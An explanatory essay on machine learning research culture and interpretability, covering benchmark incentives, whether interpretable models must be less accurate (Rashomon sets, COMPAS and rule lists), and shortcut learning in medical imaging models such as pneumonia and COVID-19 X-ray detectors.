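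Influence was easier to find further down the ranking. The team read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers highly influenced by the ten most cited interpretability papers. Of the papers outside interpretability, more than a third proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. So interpretability research leads to new techniques, although the field's best-known systems seem to draw little on it.

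The survey supports the same conclusion. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called interpretability work important and only nine said it did not affect their own work. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. 72% thought interpretability work was very important for research on bias, while 31% thought it was unimportant for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because specialists know the average paper, while outsiders have read only the best ones.

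The respondents were volunteers, and 39% of them worked on interpretability, so the survey probably overstates the field's enthusiasm. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents, and only one respondent was a practitioner in industry who did not do research. The citation data understate the amount of interpretability work, because they leave out papers that appeared only at general machine learning conferences and the blog posts in which researchers have published much of their work on mechanistic interpretability.

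More recent evidence also suggests growth. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as a large and active research area, and ICML held a workshop in 2025 on putting its findings to use. The paper's twelve authors include employees of Google DeepMind and the company Martian. Their funders include the US National Science Foundation, a US health research agency with a programme on safe and explainable AI, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Institutions are willing to pay for understanding, but showing that they pay enough would require comparing this money with what they spend on performance and with what each kind of research achieves.

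### Why a higher score may be easier to publish

Critics blame the imbalance on how researchers compete and how reviewers judge their work. Reviewers can compare a new method's score with older ones in seconds, but an explanation takes time to check. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers treat a "state-of-the-art" result, meaning the best score so far, as a requirement for publication.

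A team can improve a model's score without knowing what caused the improvement. Suppose a team adds a new component to a network, trains the network on more data and spends longer adjusting its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The changes together improved accuracy, but the new component may have contributed nothing. To find out, the team would have to remove it, tune the remaining system just as carefully and run the test again. Few teams have a strong incentive to do this, because the result might undermine their paper's claim.

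*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) makes four complaints about the field's papers, one of which is that they report gains without explaining them. The other three, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, are that authors present speculation as explanation, use mathematics to impress rather than clarify, and misuse words. Later comparisons gave some support to the complaint about unexplained gains. They found that several supposedly superior methods were not clearly better than their rivals, or even than simple baselines. Efron had given a similar warning in 2001, saying that researchers put less effort into tuning the old method than the new one.

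This is also a problem for people who care only about performance. An engineer who wants the highest score still needs to know which of three changes raised it, so that the next team can keep that change and drop the others. Sometimes authors do offer an explanation, but it is a guess they haven't labeled as one, and readers can repeat it even though nobody has tested it.

Lipton and Steinhardt give examples of these faults but don't measure how common they are. In the version published in *Research for Practice*, they attribute machine learning's strength to a large body of rigorous research and say they don't claim to give a full or balanced view. They also agree that the field tends to correct such problems, but think it does so through repeated arguments about standards, like the one they were starting.

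The choice of benchmark can also decide which method wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides a method's quality affect whether it looks superior, and that social and political pressures help determine which benchmarks become standard. This is compatible with the finding that image models kept their order when researchers recreated the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, because those researchers built new versions of the same tests with similar pictures. The ranking could still change if the field adopted a different task.

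Research on understanding suffers from some of the same incentives. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) complains that conferences would publish a new algorithm described as interpretable, but not a paper on what "interpretable" should mean or who needed interpretability. Careers depended on technical work, and technical conferences seldom published position papers. Conferences have since become more open to such papers, and ICML published one in 2026 that criticises the whole system of rewards. But Orgad and colleagues find that a new interpretability method can get published for its novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical use of an existing method as "merely engineering". If so, reviewers' preference for new techniques may hinder understanding as much as their preference for high scores.

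### The journal Distill

In 2017, researchers including Chris Olah and Shan Carter launched Distill, an online journal meant to make clear explanation count as a research contribution. Its articles were interactive, so readers could change a setting in a diagram and see how a method responded. It also published early work on reverse-engineering image networks. The volunteer editors suspended it in July 2021, citing burnout and doubts that authors needed a journal when they could publish such articles on their own websites.

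The journal Distill shows that a good explanation can take a lot of work, and that the usual academic system rewarded little of it. It is weaker evidence that researchers did not want explanations, because the editors paused the journal over the burden of running it, not for lack of readers.

### A proposal to put ideas first

*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a position paper at ICML, argues that the field rewards two kinds of work that have little to do with each other. Engineers raise benchmark scores without learning what caused the improvement, and theorists prove results about simplified models that may not apply to real ones. Diaz-Rodriguez wants reviewers to judge a paper mainly by its idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, including where the claim should hold and where it may fail.

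The idea should predict a "signature", a pattern that researchers could observe in a modern model if the idea were right, and they then design an experiment to look for it. One of the paper's examples is mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples. An engineer might combine 70% of a cat picture with 30% of a dog picture and label the result 70% cat and 30% dog. The idea is that this makes a model behave more smoothly between its training examples. The signature is that the model's scores change roughly in a straight line as the blend moves from cat to dog, which researchers can test by measuring the scores along the way. They can also mislabel some training pictures on purpose and check whether the model memorises fewer of the wrong labels, as a smoother model should.

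Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test their account of how the addition network worked. A higher score on addition would not have shown whether the account was right.

Diaz-Rodriguez also thinks that the present system has a "complexity premium", because reviewers take large models and elaborate mathematics as signs of depth. This favors large laboratories. A small group may be able to afford a well-designed experiment on a modest model, but not the many comparisons that a reviewer might demand. This concern fits the findings of Birhane and colleagues. In their sample of leading papers, the share with corporate ties, through funding or authorship, nearly doubled to 79% between 2008/09 and 2018/19.

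Diaz-Rodriguez uses an imagined study to show how reviewers go wrong. The study tests whether language models stick more closely to a topic when the prompt is longer, using prompts of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and older models that anyone can download. An imagined reviewer asks why it stops at 200, why it leaves out the best current models, and whether the finding improves a leaderboard score. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that a pattern already visible at 200 tokens can be confirmed without more computing power. That answers the leaderboard question well, but current models often work with far longer prompts, and a reader who wants to know how they behave still needs the larger experiment.

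These reviews are invented, so they illustrate the complaint but don't show how often it is justified. The paper's real examples are well-known results, and Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that much of the field's most insightful work already follows this approach, so the culture evidently rewards some explanations. It may still discourage others that are never published, but nobody can tell how many from a list of famous papers.

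A more serious objection is that researchers who design their own tests may unconsciously tune them to support the explanation they prefer. A public benchmark gives them less freedom because other people chose the task and the scoring method. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that experiments can be just as rigorous if they include negative controls, cases where the pattern should be absent if the idea is right. In the imagined study, the control is an older type of network without attention, the component that is supposed to cause the effect. Controls make it harder to find a pattern everywhere, and they would protect better against this bias if researchers committed to their predictions before seeing any results.

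### Should explanations have to be useful?

Orgad and colleagues, who work on interpretability, think their field has set too low a standard for explanations. In their view, it has plenty of methods but no agreed way to tell when it has succeeded. They propose to judge it by "actionability", which means that a study's findings about a model lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose beyond interpretability. For example, an engineer might remove harmful training data, or a doctor might learn when to overrule a prediction.

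They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" would score low on both. At the high end, a study of robot learning used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected a model, to identify demonstrations that made the robot worse. The researchers removed those demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

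Orgad and colleagues want researchers to test interpretability methods against ordinary alternatives as well as against each other. AxBench is a benchmark that compares ways of steering what a language model writes. On it, giving the model written instructions or training it a little further often worked better than methods based on its internal workings. An engineer who only wants to change the model's behaviour would have little reason to study how it works first.

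Some interpretability researchers also seem to apply the standard to each other already. At the 2025 workshop, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer flag them as insufficiently actionable. The workshop was about actionability, so its reviewers were probably stricter about it than most, and its authors had more reason than usual to meet the standard.

Orgad and colleagues' proposal is almost the reverse of Diaz-Rodriguez's. He wants researchers to rely less on benchmarks, while they envy the rest of machine learning, where benchmarks forced researchers to show results. Both care about testing, however. Orgad and colleagues argue that an explanation is less likely to be an artifact of the method that produced it if it supports a successful action. Such success is some evidence for the explanation, but a mistaken explanation can still suggest a change that happens to work. A correct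 explanation can also fail the test if written instructions achieve the same result more easily.

Some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey rejected the demand for usefulness altogether. One wrote of interpretability research, "Without it, we're not doing science." David Bau, an interpretability researcher cited in Orgad and colleagues' *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, defends curiosity on more practical grounds, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. One of Orgad and colleagues' own examples supports him. A 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored information. Orgad and colleagues, who include Geva, class the 2021 paper as low on both scales, but other researchers later used its picture of the layers to build methods for editing what a model has stored.

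Orgad and colleagues accept that this kind of exploratory work is necessary, and they don't think every paper needs an immediate use. Their standard is therefore easier to defend for a line of research over several years than for a single paper. A reviewer who applied it strictly in 2021 might have rejected the finding that the later editing methods relied on.

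## Must an understandable model be less accurate?

Many researchers assume that a model people can understand will make more mistakes than one they can't. Breiman's hepatitis data seem to support this assumption, since the random forest made fewer mistakes than the easily read logistic regression. DARPA's 2016 announcement of a research programme on explainable AI included a chart in which methods became less accurate as they became easier to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart had no numbers on its axes and was not based on any data.

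### What restricting the choice of model can cost

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the trade-off exactly without having to define interpretability. They assume only that someone can say which models count as interpretable, and can do so without looking at the training data. Let H be all the models that a training method could produce, and let I be the interpretable ones among them. If L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, then

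min L(f) over I ≥ min L(f) over H

because every model in I is also in H. Insisting on an interpretable model can therefore never lower the best achievable error on the training data.

R(f), the expected error on new cases, behaves differently. Let f̂ be the model that training selects from a class, either H or I. Its error has two parts:

R(f̂) = (lowest R in the class) + (R(f̂) − lowest R in the class)

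The first part is the approximation error, the error of the best model in the class. Restricting the class either raises this error or leaves it the same. The second part is the estimation error, which arises because a limited sample of data is not enough to identify the best model with certainty. It tends to fall when the class gets smaller, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

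Suppose that the best interpretable model would be wrong on 11% of new cases and the best model of any kind on 10%. With a few hundred training examples, estimation error might add 1 percentage point for the interpretable class and 4 points for the larger class. The interpretable model would then be wrong 12% of the time and the other model 14%. With millions of examples, both estimation errors might shrink to almost nothing, and the model from the larger class would be more accurate by about 1 point. A trade-off is therefore possible but not necessary. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the condition differently, saying that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy.

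Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it may take too long. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that predicts "yes" if every condition in list A holds, or every condition in list B, or every condition in list C. No efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule in that form, unless two classes of problems that most theorists think are different turn out to be the same. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule as a long chain of "or" statements joined by "and", each with one condition from each list. But with 20 yes-or-no facts about each case, there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 candidate statements, so the resulting model may predict perfectly and still be unreadable.

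### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's argument is about high-stakes decisions, such as those on parole or medical treatment. It has five main premises.

1. A separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, people could use the explanation as the model and throw the black box away.
2. Black boxes make high-stakes decisions worse in practice. A judge may not know that a risk score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not adjust for it. Complicated scores also invite typing errors. If a form has 130 answers and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake.
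3. When data come in tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones.
4. People who understand a model can use it to find and correct faults in the data, so interpretability may increase accuracy.
5. Many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data, and at least one of them is probably interpretable.

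She concludes that organisations should build interpretable models for these decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The first premise is true of perfect explanations, though imperfect explanations may still help some users.

The fourth premise comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. In an interview with Scallan (2026) for *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalls that her first black-box model recommended repairs that "made no sense". When she switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data. After the corrections, she says, the simple models were much more accurate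 than the black boxes had ever been.

This is good evidence for using interpretable models during development, but weaker evidence about which model to use at the end, because a black box trained on the corrected data might also have improved.

### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

The fifth premise builds on Breiman's Rashomon effect, which he named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about four characters who describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the set of models that produces this effect. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class for which

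L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where f* is the model with the lowest training error and ε is a margin that the researcher chooses. If the best model has an error of 10% and ε is 5 percentage points, every model with an error of 15% or less belongs to the set.

A large Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model. Suppose 1% of the models in a class belong to the Rashomon set, and 500 simple models are scattered through the class at random. The chance that all 500 fall outside the set is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

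Simple models aren't scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call their own version of this example artificial. They also prove a theorem under more realistic conditions. It assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees more simple models in a larger Rashomon set. But the result depends heavily on the first condition, because if every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it, some simple model must be nearly as accurate, however large the set is. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real problems.

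They therefore looked for the pattern in 38 public datasets. For each one, they estimated the size of the Rashomon set by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, with ε at 5 percentage points, and compared five learning algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests. Wherever the set was relatively large, the five algorithms performed within about 5 points of each other. But even the large sets contained only about one tree in 10³⁹. Simple models scattered at random would hardly ever fall in so small a set, so if simple models do well on these data, they must lie unusually close to the accurate complex ones.

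The experiments led to a rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats. It says that an analyst should first run several different kinds of algorithm, which is easy, and that if they perform about equally well, it is worth the greater effort of looking for an interpretable model that performs as well. Similar performance is not an infallible sign, since the algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets where the measured set was small. A margin of 5 points can also matter a great deal, since a model that is wrong 15% of the time makes 50% more mistakes than one that is wrong 10% of the time.

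In the 2026 interview, Rudin says simple models do well on problems such as loans and criminal risk because the data are noisy. Two people with identical records may behave differently, so one can't tell from the data which of many models is right, and there is no reliable detail for a complicated model to fit. In the two-part formula, noise increases the estimation error of a flexible class, which offsets the higher approximation error of a simple one.

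### Predicting who will reoffend

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. They then receive a score from 1 to 10. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

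Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a short list of rules could do as well. Rudin was a member of the team. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, prosecutors had charged 46% of them with a new crime. The team's algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

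(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The team set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 0.5% of the cases to earn its place. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest total that any way of finishing it could achieve. If that is worse than the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and everything that could grow from it. In this way it can prove that no better list exists among those it is allowed to build, usually within about ten minutes. One of its lists reads:

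- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new crime.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new crime.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new crime.
- Otherwise, predict no new crime.

The team divided the records into ten parts. For each part, they built a list from the other nine and tested it on the one held out. The lists differed slightly from one round to the next. On average, they predicted correctly for 66.5% of the held-out people. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, if a score of 5 or more counts as predicting a new crime. Results varied by nearly 2 percentage points between rounds, so the lists and COMPAS were about equally accurate. Predicting no new crime for everybody would have been correct for 54%.

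Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) found that a linear formula with only two inputs nearly matched COMPAS. The inputs were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people recruited online to predict recidivism from short descriptions of defendants. These participants were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

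The tie with COMPAS shows that, on these data, courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula with 137 questions. It is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The rule lists also had an advantage, because Angelino and colleagues fitted and tested them on records from the same county.

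More relevantly, random forests and several other standard algorithms did not differ significantly in accuracy from the rule lists on the same records. But the team gave those algorithms only 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, which left few subtle patterns to find.

Transparency did not make the predictions equal across races. Among people who did not reoffend, both the rule lists and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues could suggest a reason by reading the rules. The lists did not use race even when CORELS was allowed to include it, but they did use age and prior offences, and black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records (an average of 4.4 crimes, compared with 2.6).

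Because the COMPAS formula is not public, outsiders had to guess how it worked instead of checking. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias based on an analysis that assumed the score changed linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the formula and found that this assumption was probably wrong, in which case COMPAS need not depend on race at all.

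### Comparisons on tables of data

People are hard to predict by any method, so a tie on reoffending may be weak evidence about other subjects. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two broader comparisons. In the first, Ulf Johansson and colleagues tested transparent and black-box models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The best black-box method, random forests, beat the main transparent one by less than 5% in accuracy on average. The second, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off.

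Newer interpretable methods seem to do better. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a doctor can see on a graph how predicted risk changes with age. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that these models are competitive with random forests and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. But its figures come from the documentation of the software package that provides explainable boosting machines.

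*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a network designed to show the separate effect of each input performed about as well as its black-box counterpart. Efron's warning about new methods applies to both results, because the researchers were testing their own methods.

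Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but did not include any black boxes. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best. For yes-or-no classification, no method was consistently best, and the team could not reliably predict the best one from a dataset's properties. An analyst who tries one interpretable classifier and finds it worse than a black box therefore hasn't shown that interpretability requires giving up accuracy, because another interpretable classifier might have done better. Trying others takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce the smallest models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

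The strongest evidence for a gap comes from *TabArena* (2025), a shared benchmark that ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo rating. A random forest with default settings scores 1000, and a method with a 400-point lead should win about ten of every eleven comparisons. A tuned combination of linear models scored 919, and the best neural network scored 1569. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win, but *TabArena* also reports how far each method fell short of the best one on each dataset. On average, the best method had about 31% less error than the linear models and about 6% less than the neural network.

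Black boxes have improved since then. The new leaders include tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on great numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Such a network uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels, without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for one of these models. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, report 1676 for another, which would have led the 2025 ranking but came 11th of 99 entries.

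These results weaken Rudin's third premise as a general claim about tabular data. They may overstate how much accuracy interpretable models lose, since linear models are among the simplest interpretable methods and explainable boosting machines usually fit data more closely. But the best black boxes are more accurate than they were when Rudin wrote in 2018, so an interpretable model that matches XGBoost no longer necessarily matches the best black box.

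### Images, sound and text

No short list of rules is known to match large neural networks at recognising everyday objects, transcribing speech or translating text. In a table, people have already summarised complicated lives in columns such as "number of prior offences", but a photograph contains only pixels. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing, and a rule that used it to recognise a cat would fail if the cat moved to the left.

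Sutton's history of the field suggests that researchers have tried and failed to find accurate rules that people can understand, since they spent years building knowledge of edges and phonemes into their systems. But they wrote those rules by hand, whereas Rudin wants algorithms to find rules in data, so their failure doesn't prove that no such rules exist.

There is less reason to expect accurate simple models for images, however. Noise helps simple models when identical records lead to different outcomes, but people nearly always agree on whether a clear photograph shows a cat. Developers may also have millions of examples, which reduces the estimation error of flexible models. And a Rashomon set could contain a vast number of large networks but no simple model. Semenova and colleagues warn that their method of measuring the set may not suit images, though one of their simplest datasets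 involved telling pictures of a handwritten 0 from pictures of a 1. The difficulty seems to depend more on how complicated the task is than on whether it uses pictures.

Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. For images, she proposes to base the definition of interpretability on how experts explain their judgements to each other. Her colleagues Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others added a "prototype layer" to the end of an image network. During training, this layer picks out typical parts of the pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of bird. Given a new picture, the network measures how closely its parts resemble these prototypes and classifies the bird by a weighted sum of the similarities. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers all resemble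 those of sparrows in the training pictures.

Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues built them from. They use the comparison with prototypes to make their predictions, rather than adding it afterwards as an explanation. But the earlier layers determine what counts as similar, through a calculation too long for anyone to follow. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one head with another, but not whether it responded to the stripes, the colour or the background. These networks keep their accuracy by meeting a looser standard of interpretability than a rule list does.

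Rudin's policy proposals allow for tasks where no interpretable model is good enough. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests forbidding a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger rule could have stopped Broward County from using COMPAS, but it would permit a black box that was even slightly more accurate than any interpretable model. Under the weaker rule, a hospital or court would at least know how many more mistakes an interpretable model would make.

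## When does a high test score hide a bad solution?

Counting a model's mistakes is a fair way to judge it only if the test can reveal the mistakes that matter. Held-out data usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model that relies on those shortcuts can still score well. The best-documented examples come from medicine, and they are the strongest practical argument for examining how a model works before relying on it.

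### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. With such predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

The project compared models by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they considered the network too risky to use on patients.

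The reason was a rule learned by another method, which was less accurate than the network but had rules people could read. According to this rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for such patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the records. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

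The rule was accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients intensively, but the project's purpose was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A hospital that trusted the rule might send asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The records showed how often asthma patients died with intensive treatment, not how often they would die without it, which is an example of Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

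The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although they couldn't see it there. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For instance, if pregnant women also received intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

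About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another set of records from the project, with 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They fitted models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The most accurate was a close relative of the explainable boosting machine, with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

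This readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the readable model came close to matching it.

Each term is a graph, and the graph for asthma showed a lower risk. An expert can delete this graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

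A held-out test would not have prompted any of these repairs. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so deleting the asthma term would, if anything, lower the model's score.

This safeguard depends on people having time to look at every graph and noticing when one is wrong. Caruana and colleagues also used their method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model was as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of about 0.78, but had more than 4,000 terms. The team examined only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients.

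### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The pneumonia records had a column for asthma, which people could inspect. An X-ray has only pixels, so a network may use a cue that nobody has named. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, Mount Sinai and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a group of hospitals and clinics in Indiana.

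1. Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department.
2. The hospitals' images look different. For example, technicians place a metal marker in the picture to distinguish left from right, and its appearance varies between hospitals. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of these images, and most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own.
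3. During training, a network can therefore lower its loss by predicting a higher risk for every image that looks like Mount Sinai's.
4. The held-out images contain the same mixture of hospitals, so the shortcut works on them too.
5. In the Indiana images, sick and healthy patients come from the same source, so recognising the source does not help to tell them apart.

Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and ranking by hospital gets all of those pairs right.

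The network's AUC was 0.931 on the pooled data from two hospitals, but when Zech and colleagues scored the hospitals separately, it was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled score exaggerated how well the network could find pneumonia at either hospital or in Indiana, where it did no worse than at the two hospitals that supplied its training data.

The team then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut raised the test score but made the network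 worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap is large.

### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had often taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources could reveal the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach by combining NIH images from before the pandemic with COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites. They also built a second dataset, with all images from one region of Spain, that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

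DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish one. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset scored 0.995 on their own held-out images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Simpler models had a similar gap, so the size of the networks did not cause it.

To find out which cues the networks used, the team made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Because such maps can mislead, the team tested them by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Fewer than 1% of random swaps of the same size had as large an effect.

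The external test had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations identified the cause. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts can also work on external data. If more men than women in both datasets had COVID-19, a network could score higher on both tests by recognising a patient's sex. They showed that networks could recognise sex at new hospitals, and that their own networks relied on patients' positions in a way that partly carried over between datasets. They conclude that hospitals should require explanations before using such models.

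### When chance decides what a model learns

In the X-ray studies, a bad cue improved performance on the training data, so other networks trained on the same data would probably have learned it too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when the training data don't favor a bad cue. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. These models all belong to the same Rashomon set, and their test scores give no reason to choose one over another.

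D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design on the same ImageNet pictures. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the starting parameters. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of how it ranked on the pixelated ones. Larger networks that had first trained on many more pictures varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the pixelated copies.

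The team found the same problem when it trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only random details. The networks' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on images from the new one.

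Underspecification requires more testing, because a good result for one network does not guarantee that the next one from the same procedure will be as good. Developers who retrain a model every month need to repeat the tests every month. But underspecification also means they may be able to choose a more robust model without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards, but newer ones have similar faults. Pathology foundation models are large networks that convert microscope images of tissue into features that other programs can use for diagnosis. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their features identified the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When a program using these features misclassified a cancer,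 the error was often due to similar-looking images from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a later evaluation of 20 models found none fully robust to differences between hospitals.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to make a diagnosis. But the paper also reports that diagnostic errors increased when researchers deliberately linked hospitals with diagnoses in the training data.

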